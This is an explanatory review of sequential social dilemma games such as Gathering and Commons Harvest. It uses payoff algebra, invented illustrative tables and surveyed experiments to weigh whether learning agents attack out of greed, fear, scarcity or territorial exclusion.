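# Scarcity, Attack and Territory in Sequential Social Dilemma Games

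## The games, and what greed and fear mean in them

A sequential social dilemma is a simulated world in which several agents gather resources over many time steps. Each agent can gain at the others' expense, but all of them lose if everyone does this. Researchers in multi-agent learning use these worlds to study when agents that learn by trial and error cooperate and when they fight. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea along with two games.

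In Gathering, one of the two games, two agents collect apples from a patch on a grid. Each apple earns a point and grows back after a while. Each agent also has a beam, and two hits from it remove the other agent from the game for a fixed time. Researchers call this tagging or zapping, and it earns no points itself. Suppose the two agents pick apples side by side for a while, then one turns and fires until the other disappears. Someone watching a recording couldn't tell why the agent fired. It may gain by having the patch to itself. Its partner may have hit it so often that firing first now earns more than waiting. Or the firing may be a habit left over from training that never reduced the agent's reward enough to die out.

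Scholars of war face the same problem with states. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, observes that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss. Conduct alone rarely shows which, so historians consult archives. With simulated agents, an experimenter can instead change the payoffs, or add a partner that never fires, and run the encounter again. Interpreting the results requires exact definitions of the game and its payoffs.

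### The world and the learners

Gathering is a partially observable Markov game, the form that most research on mixed motives uses, according to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023). Its state is a full description of the world at one time step, including where each agent stands, which way it faces and which apples have grown back. At every step, all the agents choose an action at the same time. A transition function turns the current state and the chosen actions into the next state, possibly with some randomness, and each agent has a reward function that turns the current state and actions into points. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions. "Partially observable" means that agents see only part of the state. In Gathering, an agent sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side, so it can't see a rival behind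 it.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for anything the agent might observe. An agent's long-run payoff under a given pair of policies is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Leibo and colleagues used 0.99 by default, so a point earned 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point now. Discounting matters particularly for attack, because the shooter spends time aiming now and benefits only later, while the rival is away.

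Agents learn their policies by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that led to reward more likely. In Gathering, each agent has its own deep Q-network, a neural network that takes the agent's current view and estimates the discounted future reward for each of eight possible actions. Training moves the estimate for an action toward the reward it brought plus the discounted estimate for the best action at the next view. The agent takes either the action with the highest estimate or a random one. The share of random actions starts at 100 per cent and falls to 10 per cent.

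These learners are independent, meaning that each treats the other as part of the environment, like the regrowth of apples, and has no model of the other's aims or of how the other learns. When one agent's policy changes, the other's experience changes too, so each learns in an environment that keeps changing. Du and colleagues note that this scheme generally has trouble converging. Leibo and colleagues accept that because they want to describe what such learners do rather than design better ones. In their view, the agents capture only the part of cooperative behaviour that arises from habit.

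Independent learning also limits what "fear" can mean. If peaceful picking near another agent has tended to end in a beam hit, its estimated value there drops. Firing may then have the higher estimated value, even if nothing in the network represents a threat.

### Four payoffs and three games

The older model of a social dilemma is the matrix game, in which two players each choose once, to cooperate or to defect. At the apple patch, cooperating means leaving the other agent alone and defecting means attacking it. There are four payoffs. R is what each player gets when both cooperate, and P is what each gets when both defect. When one defects on a cooperator, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. (The letters stand for reward, punishment, temptation and sucker.) The game is a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

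1. R > P, so that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats being the victim.
3. 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

The last condition contains the two motives, greed and fear. Greed is T − R, the gain from attacking a peaceful agent. Fear is P − S, the gain from attacking instead of staying peaceful when the other agent attacks. Both are differences between payoffs, and an agent can have either without any inner state resembling the emotion.

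Three classic games cover the possible combinations of greed and fear in a social dilemma. The first number in each pair below is the row player's payoff. Greed and fear are each calculated by subtracting one of these payoffs from another.

| Game | Both cooperate (R, R) | Row cooperates, column defects (S, T) | Row defects, column cooperates (T, S) | Both defect (P, P) | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
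| Chicken | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Stag Hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag, which each of them prefers to anything else they could get. A hunter who runs after a rabbit gets the rabbit but ruins the hunt for the rest. His only reason to leave his post is the suspicion that another hunter will leave too. In Chicken, each player is tempted to exploit a partner who gives way, and the worst outcome is that neither gives way. Jervis (1978) writes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that the Prisoner's Dilemma contains "offensive as well as defensive incentives to defect".

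A little algebra shows how differently the three games treat expectations. Let p be the probability that the other agent attacks. The expected gain from attacking rather than staying peaceful is then

(1 − p) × greed + p × fear.

With the numbers in the table, the expected gain from attacking rather than staying peaceful is 2p − 1 in the Stag Hunt, where p is the probability that the other player attacks. Attacking is therefore better only if the other player is more likely than not to attack. In Chicken the gain is 1 − 2p, so attacking is better only if the other player will probably stay peaceful. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the gain is 1 for any p, so attacking is always better.

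Scarcity can change any of these payoffs. Jervis gives the example of a hunter who will starve if he does not eat today. He is likely to chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions, and more likely still if they are starving too. Hunger lowers S, the payoff for returning empty-handed. If S falls from 0 to −10, fear rises from 1 to 11, while greed stays the same. The hunter will then desert if the chance of being deserted is just over one in twelve. So a finding that agents attack more when food is short does not by itself show that they attack for gain.

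Greed and fear also remain meaningful under some kinds of inequality between the agents. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner's prior conviction adds five years to every possible sentence. That prisoner's best outcome is worse than the other's worst, so comparing their raw payoffs would mislead. Greed and fear are differences within one agent's own payoffs, so the five years cancel out and both prisoners have a greed of 1 and a fear of 1.

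### From trained policies to a payoff matrix

An agent in a Markov game takes many actions, such as picking apples, turning and firing, rather than choosing once whether to attack. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the words "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies. They define a sequential social dilemma as a triple (M, Πᶜ, Πᴰ), where M is a Markov game and Πᶜ and Πᴰ are disjoint sets of cooperative and defecting policies. For one policy from each set and a starting state s, R(s) is the long-run payoff to each agent when both follow the cooperative policy, and the other pairings give P(s), S(s) and T(s) in the same way. M is a sequential social dilemma if there are states for which these four payoffs meet the four conditions above. Demir and colleagues still use this definition in 2026.

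Aggressiveness comes in degrees, so cooperative and defecting policies are defined by thresholds on a measure of behaviour. In Gathering, the measure is the rate of beam use, which is the number of times an agent fires divided by the time during which both agents are in play. Policies below a lower threshold count as cooperative (Πᶜ), policies above an upper threshold count as defecting (Πᴰ), and those in between belong to neither set.

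Leibo and colleagues measured the payoffs by having trained agents play each other. They trained agents under many settings of the environment, then took cooperative policies from the settings that had produced little firing and defecting policies from those that had produced a lot. For each of two players they drew one policy of each kind, played the two players' policies against each other for an episode, and entered the scores in a two-by-two table. They repeated this with fresh draws until the averages settled. This gave an empirical payoff matrix for each setting tested, and the matrix's greed and fear values show which classic game it resembles.

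Most of the dilemmas found in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed is a motive to attack because an agent gets all the apples while its rival is out of the game. Fear is also a motive because a peaceful agent facing an attacker never gets time alone at the patch, whereas two attackers typically tag each other by turns, so each gets some.

The beam-use rate is a weak guide to motive because it records how often an agent fires but not what happened before each shot. An agent that only fires back will be classed as peaceful or aggressive depending on its partner. Policies classed as cooperative may also fire occasionally, since they only have to stay below a threshold. If they do, the measured T − R includes some protection from those shots as well as the gain in apples.

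A two-by-two matrix also cannot represent a third agent. For larger groups, researchers often use a Schelling diagram, which plots what a cooperator and a defector each earn against the number of others who cooperate. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) use these diagrams in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* to match four environments to classic game types. They also name a fourth type of matrix game, Harmony, which is not a dilemma because it has neither greed nor fear.

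### Predation, defence and two models of war

Opportunistic predation is attack that benefits the attacker even when the other agent is known to be harmless. Defensive escalation is attack that benefits the attacker only because the other agent has attacked or may attack, and it includes both retaliation and pre-emption. The formula above distinguishes the two because only greed remains when p is zero. If greed is positive, predation benefits the attacker. If greed is not positive but attack still benefits the attacker at the true value of p, the attack is defensive.

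Under this strict rule, an agent with a greed of 1 and a fear of 50 counts as a predator because it would gain a little by attacking a harmless neighbour, even though its reason for attacking a dangerous one is almost entirely defensive. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the sizes of greed and fear therefore matter as well as their signs.

Jervis drew a parallel distinction in international relations in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) restates it as two models of how wars begin. In the spiral model, each side wrongly sees the other as a menace and relies on threats to keep the peace, and the threats confirm the other's suspicions. In the deterrence model, an aggressor underestimates how willing its opponents are to fight, sometimes because it mistook their offers of compromise for weakness. The two models call for opposite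 remedies, according to the MIT OpenCourseWare teaching handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017), because conciliation calms a spiral but invites an aggressor to ask for more, while firmness stops an aggressor but worsens a spiral.

A spiral failure is conflict between agents that each want only security but mistake each other's precautions for hostility. A deterrence failure is conflict that starts because an agent seeking gain expects too little resistance.

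The Stag Hunt fits the first of these and Chicken the second because p affects the incentive to attack differently in each. In a fear-only game, anything that makes an agent look more likely to attack gives its partner more reason to attack, so threats backfire and reassurance works. In a greed-only game, the more likely an agent is to fight back, the less its partner gains by attacking. Jervis ties Chicken to the logic of deterrence, where each side tries to convince the other that it will stand firm. In a single play of the Prisoner's Dilemma above, neither threats nor reassurance can make peace the better choice. Only repeated play can do that, because an attack in one round then affects how the attacker is treated in later ones.

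The fit is loose in several places, though. Greed and fear are facts about payoffs, while the two failures also involve beliefs. Two Stag Hunts with identical payoffs can end in lasting peace or constant fighting, depending on what each player expects, and Jervis lists expectations as a factor separate from the payoffs. Deterrence also depends on beliefs. His article *Deterrence and Perception* points out that it can fail when the two sides hold different beliefs about how much a punishment would hurt or how likely it is.

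According to Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, the deterrence model also assumes that the adversary is highly expansionist, shares few interests with the defender, knows that the defender has no designs on it, and sees concessions as weakness. A greed-only matrix captures at most the first of these assumptions and fits poorly with the second, because both players in Chicken badly want to avoid mutual attack. Glaser's main criticism of the two models is that they overlook states that are both greedy and insecure. In game terms, such states face a Prisoner's Dilemma, the most common dilemma in Gathering, so pairing each model with one game leaves out the case that matters most for these experiments. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) goes further and argues that the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt are usually inadequate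 models of conflict under anarchy.

Independent learners also strain the analogy, because they hold no beliefs about motives that could be mistaken. They can still produce something that looks like a spiral. One agent fires more, so the other gets less from peaceful picking and learns to fire more, and so on. Van Evera's course note *Three Types of Spirals* counts any self-reinforcing conflict as a spiral, which would include this one. But Jervis warns that a spiral process does not prove the spiral model. Tension between Japan and the United States rose step by step through the 1930s, and in his account the steps mostly revealed aims that were incompatible from the start. Two agents whose beam use climbs together over training could likewise be driven by fear or be getting better at exploiting each other, and the curve would look much the same in either case.

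Work on these games offers four explanations of attack: agents fire to monopolise scarce resources, they fire to hold and manage territory, attacks spread through insecurity between neighbours, and attack rates reflect what is easy to learn. These are interpretations of behaviour rather than the positions of rival schools, and Leibo and colleagues offer three of them for Gathering alone. They attribute attack to the temptation to take all the apples and to the danger of being removed by a rival. They also argue that agents with larger networks attacked more because hitting a moving target is harder to learn than picking apples.

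## The case that agents attack to monopolise scarce resources

Predation is the simplest explanation of attack in Gathering. An agent that removes its rival has every apple to itself until the rival returns, and when apples are scarce, it may gain more apples this way than it loses by taking time to aim. The main evidence comes from the 2017 experiment in which Leibo and colleagues introduced the game. They varied how quickly apples grew back and measured how often the agents learned to fire.

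### The scarcity experiment

An agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a set number of steps, called the respawn time. Agents can fire a beam in a straight line, and two hits remove a rival from the game for a set number of steps, called the removal time. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so with a removal time of 50, each removal would keep the victim out for a twentieth of the episode.

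Leibo and colleagues varied the respawn time and the removal time across a grid of settings. A longer respawn time makes apples scarcer. A longer removal time keeps the victim away, and so leaves the shooter alone, for longer. They call the removal time "conflict cost", which describes its effect on the victim better than its effect on the shooter. At each setting they trained agents for 40 million steps, equivalent to 40,000 full episodes, and then measured how often the agents used the beam.

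Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removals were long, and less aggressive when apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the rate of fire changed with further training, it almost always rose. The rates appear only in plots, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

One strength of this design is that the experimenters set the scarcity. In some related games, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so agents that pick too fast cause their own shortage. Shortage could then lead to fighting, or fighting to shortage. In Gathering, the respawn time doesn't depend on what the agents do, so fighting can't cause the shortage.

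*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a summary for general readers, explains the result as predation. When there are enough apples, the agents learn to coexist. As apples become fewer, they learn that tagging the other agent can give them time alone with the remaining apples.

### Greed and fear in the measured payoffs

The payoff matrices give some support to that explanation. Leibo and colleagues estimated one for each combination of respawn and removal time. Some of these matrices weren't social dilemmas, either because mutual peace paid no better than mutual attack or because there was neither greed nor fear. Most of the rest were Prisoner's Dilemmas. (Wolfpack, a hunting game that they analysed in the same way, produced Chicken and Stag Hunt matrices as well.)

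In most of the settings that were dilemmas, then, an aggressive policy earned more than a peaceful one even against a peaceful rival, so an agent could have profited from opportunistic predation, whatever other factors were present.

Fear was also positive, because attackers that take turns removing each other do better than a victim that never fires. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a patch yields 200 apples in an episode, and one agent working alone could pick them all. An attacker needs 10 steps to line up and land two hits, and picks nothing during that time. The victim is then away for 40 steps, so each round of attack takes 50 steps and an episode has room for 20 rounds.

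Two peaceful agents collect 100 apples each. An attacker with a peaceful rival has the patch to itself for 40 steps in every 50 and collects 160. Its victim picks at its usual rate for the other 10 steps and collects 20. When two attackers take turns, neither picks anything during the 10 steps of fighting, but each has the patch to itself afterwards in half of the rounds, so each collects 80. That is less than the 100 apples each would collect if both were peaceful, but four times what the victim gets.

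### Why plentiful apples matter to the argument

The strongest evidence that agents attack to monopolise apples comes from settings where they stop attacking. Tagging a rival earns no points, so it can benefit an agent only by changing how many apples that agent collects. If monopoly is the motive, agents should stop attacking when removing a rival no longer gets them more apples.

Leibo and colleagues compared agents that discounted future rewards to different degrees and found that the more patient ones generally attacked more. But when apples were very abundant, even the patient agents didn't learn to attack. Apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, so a rival took nothing that the agent could have used.

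The invented patch behaves the same way. Suppose no agent can pick more than 200 apples in an episode, however many there are. The table gives the payoffs for three levels of supply, with everything else unchanged.

| Apples the patch can yield | Both peaceful (R) | Attacker with peaceful rival (T) | Both attack (P) | Peaceful victim (S) | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 80 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
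| 200 | 100 | 160 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 400 or more | 200 | 160 | 80 | 40 | −40 | 40 |

With 400 apples, both agents can pick at full speed, so attacking a peaceful rival only wastes time and leaves the attacker 40 apples worse off. Greed reaches zero at a supply of 320 apples, where an agent with a peaceful rival would collect 160 whether or not it attacked.

Firing faded in rich settings and persisted in poor ones, so what agents learned about firing depended on what they could gain from it. This also counts against the idea that firing was just left over from the random behaviour of early training. If it were, there would be no obvious reason for the difference between rich and poor settings.

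### The objection from fear

The main objection is that scarcity changes fear as well as greed. In the table, a fall in supply from 400 apples to 200 raises greed from −40 to 60 and fear from 40 to 60. Agents that fire more after such a change may be exploiting a harmless neighbour or trying to avoid being exploited themselves, and the rate of fire alone can't distinguish the two. The other half of the grid has a similar problem, because a longer removal time raises both the shooter's gain and the victim's loss.

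In the bottom row, where apples are abundant, greed is negative but fear is still 40, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. An agent whose rival always attacks would still do better to shoot back, since it would collect 80 apples instead of 40. Leibo and colleagues write that agents have no motivation to defect in such rich settings, but in the invented patch that is true only if the rival is more likely than not to stay peaceful. Peace can last at high abundance because nobody gains by starting a fight, even though fear would keep a fight going. The disappearance of attack therefore suggests that greed is needed to start a conflict, but it is much weaker evidence about how much of the firing in poor settings is defensive.

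Both motives could operate from the start of training. Random actions alone made each agent fire on about an eighth of its steps at first, and on a little over 1 per cent by the end. Most of these shots probably missed, but both agents always had a working beam, so neither ever trained alongside a rival that was certain to be harmless.

This objection weakens the case for predation but doesn't defeat it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, attacking earns more reward whatever the rival does, so greed alone is enough to produce attacks. But once some firing has started, fear alone could also produce many of them, and the scarcity experiment doesn't separate the two effects. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) describes a larger game with a shared stock of apples, in which conflict first breaks out in great scarcity, when agents discover that tagging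 a rival saves apples for themselves, and later spreads to conditions of greater abundance. This order hints that predation starts the conflict, though its spread could equally come from fear or better aim.

### Whether less food always means more attack

*Resource defense and monopolization in a marked population of ruby-throated hummingbirds* summarises an ecological theory that predicts a different curve, in which animals usually defend food most at intermediate levels of abundance. When food is very plentiful, chasing others away wastes energy and time and may expose the defender to predators. When food is very scarce, the area an animal would need to defend may be too large to keep clear of competitors.

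Results in Gathering match this theory when apples are plentiful but not when they are scarce. A likely reason is that an attacker gives up only the apples it could have picked while aiming. As apples become scarcer, both this loss and the gain from attacking shrink. In the first two rows of the table, attacking a peaceful rival raises the attacker's harvest by 60 per cent whether the patch yields 100 apples or 200. By contrast, a hummingbird uses energy to chase a rival however little nectar it stands to gain.

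Adding a fixed penalty for attack to the invented patch restores the ecologists' curve, in which attacking a harmless rival pays at the middle level of supply and at neither extreme. Suppose each round of attack takes 2 points from the shooter, or 40 over the episode. At a supply of 200 apples, greed falls from 60 to 20, so attack still pays. At 100 apples it falls from 30 to −10, and at 400 it is −80, so attack does not pay at either level. The 2017 finding that the poorest settings produce a lot of aggression may therefore depend on the beam carrying no penalty, which experimenters could check by deducting points for each shot.

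### Tests of the scarcity pattern since 2017

Early experiments with many agents also supported this view, though less clearly than Gathering did. In a food-gathering demonstration from *MAgent* (2017), a platform for simulating large numbers of agents, agents learned to rush for the limited food and then try to kill any agent that came close. Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients*, varied crowding in a survival game. A population of 225 agents gathered food without killing, but when there were 630, agents far from the food attacked others.

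The extra agents left less food for each, but they also put more targets within reach. A kill in that game also carried a reward and a small penalty, whereas a tag in Gathering carries no points. The result therefore can't show that agents attacked for the food.

Recent versions of Gathering mostly don't test the effect of scarcity. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had language models write the agents' policies as computer programs. Ten agents played with a removal time of 25 steps, and apples also took 25 steps to grow back in every run, so scarcity never changed. Models that received only the average reward as feedback between drafts wrote programs with elaborate combat routines. When they also received measures such as equality and peace, they wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never attacked. The two kinds of feedback led to nearly the same group harvest,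 at 4.58 and 4.59 apples per step with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These programs couldn't have tested predation, because all ten agents ran the same code and the language model's instructions were to maximise the average reward per agent. Taking an apple from another copy adds nothing to that average, so the goal contained no greed in the sense of T − R. The combat routines may reflect the language model's assumptions about games with a beam. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), another project in which language models write policies for Gathering, the best program also gave each agent its own territory.

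*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, including Leibo, 2026), the newest benchmark in this line, varies how food grows to test whether language-model agents can discover hidden rules for reward and regrowth and adapt to one another. The agents harvest apples in an orchard, and every team of agents eventually used them up. A picked apple can grow back only while others remain nearby, so the agents partly create their own scarcity. This would make even a full record of attacks harder to interpret than the Gathering results.

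Two recent simulations outside the Gathering family show that how often agents attack depends on what they can gain, but not how scarcity affects attacks. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) let populations that reached over 60,000 agents evolve by mutation and selection, without a reward function. A dead agent drops the resources it was carrying, and its killer can eat them. Agents that could see evolved to attack fairly rarely, and about three quarters of their attacks killed. Attacks became rarer when the experimenters made them weaker. This is literal predation, in which the attacker gains food from its victim, so attacking would benefit it even if the agents weren't competing for the same food.

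The other simulation models weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings and signal to one another with electric pulses. Singh, Johnson-Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Electrosensing and Communication in MARL-trained Weakly Electric Fish Collectives*, trained fish-like agents to forage and gave them no positive reward for aggression. The agents still bit one another, and larger ones tended to bite smaller ones. Larger agents received a smaller penalty in aggressive encounters, which encouraged this asymmetry. The researchers analysed a single policy, chosen partly because size affected how much food its agents got.

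The researchers varied the number of food patches from one to five and compared how much the fish ate and how unequally they shared it. In a different test, which bears most on predation, they switched off the sense that detects other fish at long range. Biting increased, but the total amount of food eaten stayed the same. An increase in attacks therefore doesn't necessarily mean that food has become scarcer.

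Simulations with language-model agents give the clearest sign that the 2017 pattern may not be general. In *TerraLingua* (2026), such agents gather food, reproduce and die in a shared world, and they were more aggressive and territorial when resources were abundant than in the other conditions. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) found aggression in only some of the models it tested, although it placed them all in the same world. These agents bring habits from their training on text, whereas the agents in Gathering learned whether to fire only from how firing affected the number of apples they collected. The *TerraLingua* result therefore counts against treating scarcity as a cause of attack in every kind of agent, but it doesn't refute the Gathering result. None of these recent studies repeats the original grid of respawn and removal times with independent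 learners, so the evidence for the 2017 pattern still comes mainly from the original experiment.

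## The case that agents attack to hold and manage territory

An agent may also gain by keeping a rival away from apples that haven't grown yet. In Gathering this hardly matters, because every apple grows back on a fixed schedule. But if regrowth depends on how many apples the agents leave, a rival that picks too fast also destroys future harvests, so driving it off protects the supply. On this view, the purpose of attack is exclusion, which means keeping others away from a resource by force or by position. Most of the evidence comes from the commons game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*.

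### How the commons game works

Twelve agents collect apples on a large grid, earning one point per apple. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and a single hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps. As in Gathering, each agent has its own deep Q-network and hits carry no points.

After an agent picks an apple, another may grow in its place at each step, with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares.

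| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step (p) | Average wait in steps | Present value of the next apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.83 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 | 0.91 |

The first two columns give the rule of the game, and the other two follow from it. If the number of nearby apples stays the same, the next apple from a bare spot is worth γp / (1 − γ(1 − p)) points now, where γ is the discount factor of 0.99. If the agents pick every apple in an area, none grow back there before the episode ends.

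Sharing a patch leads to overpicking. Suppose six bare spots each have three apples nearby, and one apple is close to all six. Picking that apple earns 1 point but cuts the value of each bare spot from 0.83 to 0.50, a total loss of about 2 points. An agent with the patch to itself bears the whole loss, so it does better to wait. An agent that shares the patch equally with eleven others bears only about 0.17 points of the loss, so it picks. Waiting would probably not save the apple, since another agent could take it.

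The learning algorithm can learn to harvest patiently when an agent has no one to share with. An agent trained alone on a small map learned a nearly optimal route that kept its apples growing back.

### Peace, collapse and conflict

Twelve agents that trained together on an open map went through three phases. For about the first 900 episodes they were peaceful. They began by moving at random and picking any apples they came across, and apples stayed plentiful. They gained nothing from tagging and soon stopped, while they got better at finding the areas where apples were densest.

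The agents then became so good at picking apples that they stripped the whole map by about halfway through an episode, and nothing could grow back. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when they moved at random.

The recovery and the fighting both began at around episode 1,500. As the fighting spread from conditions of great scarcity to conditions of greater abundance, total harvests rose until they slightly exceeded their original level, and apples lasted through the whole episode.

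Tagging helped preserve the apples because tagged agents can't harvest while they are out of the game. Twelve agents have 12,000 steps between them in an episode, and each tag takes away 25. So 120 tags would cut the average number of harvesters from twelve to nine, and 240 would cut it to six. When the experimenters disabled the tagging beam and trained the agents again, the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended. This is good evidence that tagging preserved the apples, and that the agents hadn't simply learned restraint over time.

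It is weaker evidence about why the agents tagged. On open ground, a healthier apple stock benefits every agent still in play, so the tagger gets only a share. The apple that the victim would otherwise have taken is a more immediate reward, and the experimenters use it to explain the first attacks. Conservation may therefore have been a by-product of tagging rather than the reason for it.

The spread of tagging into richer conditions fits the territorial view better. Abundance is less secure in the commons game than in Gathering because each apple a rival picks from a full patch slows regrowth. An agent can therefore benefit from removing the rival long before apples run short. But fear and better aim could also explain the spread.

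### One armed agent among twelve

In a further experiment, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam, so it was never at risk of being tagged. It still learned to control a particular area and tag agents that entered. It ranged over a smaller part of the map than the others and collected more apples. The apple stock generally stayed healthy inside its territory, while the eleven unarmed agents used up the apples across most of the map.

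This result shows that agents can learn to attack without any threat of attack. The attacks count as opportunistic predation, but they also protected the armed agent's future harvest. Its neighbours had no beam, but they could still ruin the patch by overpicking. Greed in this game includes both the apples an attacker takes from its rival and the apples it saves from overpicking.

The design gave one agent a large advantage, so it can't show whether equally armed agents would divide a map the same way. But the researchers point to two human parallels. In some lobster fisheries, people divide the fishing grounds, and in a laboratory experiment, players of a similar harvesting game formed territories on their own.

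### Entrances and inequality

To test exclusion among equally equipped agents, the researchers gave all twelve a beam and varied the walls between maps. Three maps had the same number of apples in the same places. The first had four walled regions with one entrance each, the second had three entrances to each region, and the third had no interior walls. A fourth map had one entrance per region, but the apples in one region were denser and grew back faster.

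The outcome they measured was equality, defined as

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ),

where N is the number of agents and Rᵢ is the number of apples that agent i collects. It is 1 if all the agents collect the same number, and about 0.08 if one agent out of twelve collects everything.

Equality was lower on the maps where exclusion was easier. On maps with single entrances, the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. The other agents eventually caught up on the map with equal regions, but never did on the map with one rich region. On maps with extra entrances or no walls, learning this first gave no such advantage.

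Comparing the three matched maps is more informative than following one population through training, because the apple layout stayed the same while excluding other agents became harder. The comparison suggests that attack depends on what an agent can keep at a location, as well as on how much food there is. But inequality is an indirect sign of exclusion. Walls also change agents' routes and how often they meet, and a low equality score doesn't show who fired at whom or from where.

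### What the Schelling diagrams show

The researchers used Schelling diagrams to compare tagging with not tagging among twelve agents. The horizontal axis shows how many agents follow non-tagging policies, and three curves show the average return for taggers, for non-taggers, and for all agents.

After 3,000 episodes of training, an agent got more reward by tagging than by not tagging, whatever the others did. Tagging was therefore dominant, and self-interested agents should all end up tagging. But the group's average reward was highest with seven non-taggers and five taggers.

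*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) explains how to find greed and fear in such a diagram. Greed is present if defecting earns more reward than cooperating when nearly everyone else cooperates, and fear is present if defecting earns more when few others cooperate. If tagging counts as defection, the late diagram contains both, as a Prisoner's Dilemma does. But refusing to tag is not quite the same as cooperating, because the two-player definition of a social dilemma requires that steady cooperation do better than a mixture of exploiters and victims, and in the commons game a mixture did best.

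When more than five agents were already non-taggers, replacing another tagger with a non-tagger raised the returns of the remaining taggers and lowered those of the non-taggers. The non-taggers therefore did better with an extra tagger around, even though it could tag them. Theft alone would be unlikely to have that effect. More plausibly, the extra tagger kept some harvesters out of play and so preserved apples for the rest. Earlier in training, after 500 episodes, the same replacement lowered returns for both groups.

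### Rooms built for defence

Researchers at DeepMind later included defensible rooms in Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent tests. Each map with its rules is called a substrate. A scenario places the focal agents, which are the ones under test, in a substrate with pretrained background agents they have never met. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes three substrates based on the commons game, all called Commons Harvest. Apples regrow more slowly than in the original game. If a bare spot has one apple nearby, the chance that an apple regrows there is 0.001 at each step, so the average wait is 1,000 steps.

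In Commons Harvest Closed, the apples grow in walled rooms that one agent can defend. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) explain in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* that agents inside a room can learn to tag invaders as they come down the corridor. An agent can count on the room's future apples only once its defence works, and it then has a reason to pick them slowly.

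One scenario places two focal agents inside the rooms and fills the rest of the map with background agents that never tag but pick unsustainably. The best-known solution is for the focal agents to keep the background agents out of the rooms. Like the lone armed agent, the focal agents face no danger from a beam, but they have something to protect. If defence meant only responding to being shot at, all their shots would count as predation.

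Learners don't always find the territorial solution, however. In another scenario, background agents tag others and try to take rooms for themselves. Even agents trained directly on this scenario scored no better than agents that acted at random. Agapiou and colleagues also point out that agents could take turns in a room instead of excluding others. This might produce the same harvest with less inequality, but the team had never seen agents learn it spontaneously.

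In Commons Harvest Partnership, each room has two entrances, so a pair of agents has to defend it together. Each must guard one side and rely on the other to do the same and not overpick. The developers knew that agents find this hard to learn, so they trained "good partners" by penalising them for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. The agents came to treat the line almost as a wall, which gave each of them something like a single-entrance room, and they learned to guard a door and harvest sustainably on their own side. An observer could easily mistake this for trust, but it came from a penalty that is absent when the agents are tested. Even reliable joint defence is therefore poor evidence of why an agent defends.

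### When territory is worth defending

Guarding a room takes time that an agent could spend picking, so the territorial view is incomplete without an explanation of when defence is worthwhile. Biologists explain this with the theory of economic defendability. Brown (1964), in *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems*, argued that competition favours aggression only if an animal can defend what it competes for without using too much time and energy or taking too much risk. More animals or less food therefore increase competition, but do not necessarily lead to more territorial behaviour.

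Brown's examples show that animals can compete for food without being able to defend it, and vice versa. Brandt's cormorants find all their food at sea, where guarding a feeding area would be impractical, so they should not evolve feeding territories however fierce the competition for fish. They do defend the small area around the nest. Sage grouse could perhaps physically defend a food supply for their young, but food is not scarce at that season. Defending it would waste effort, and a conspicuous male near the nest could attract predators.

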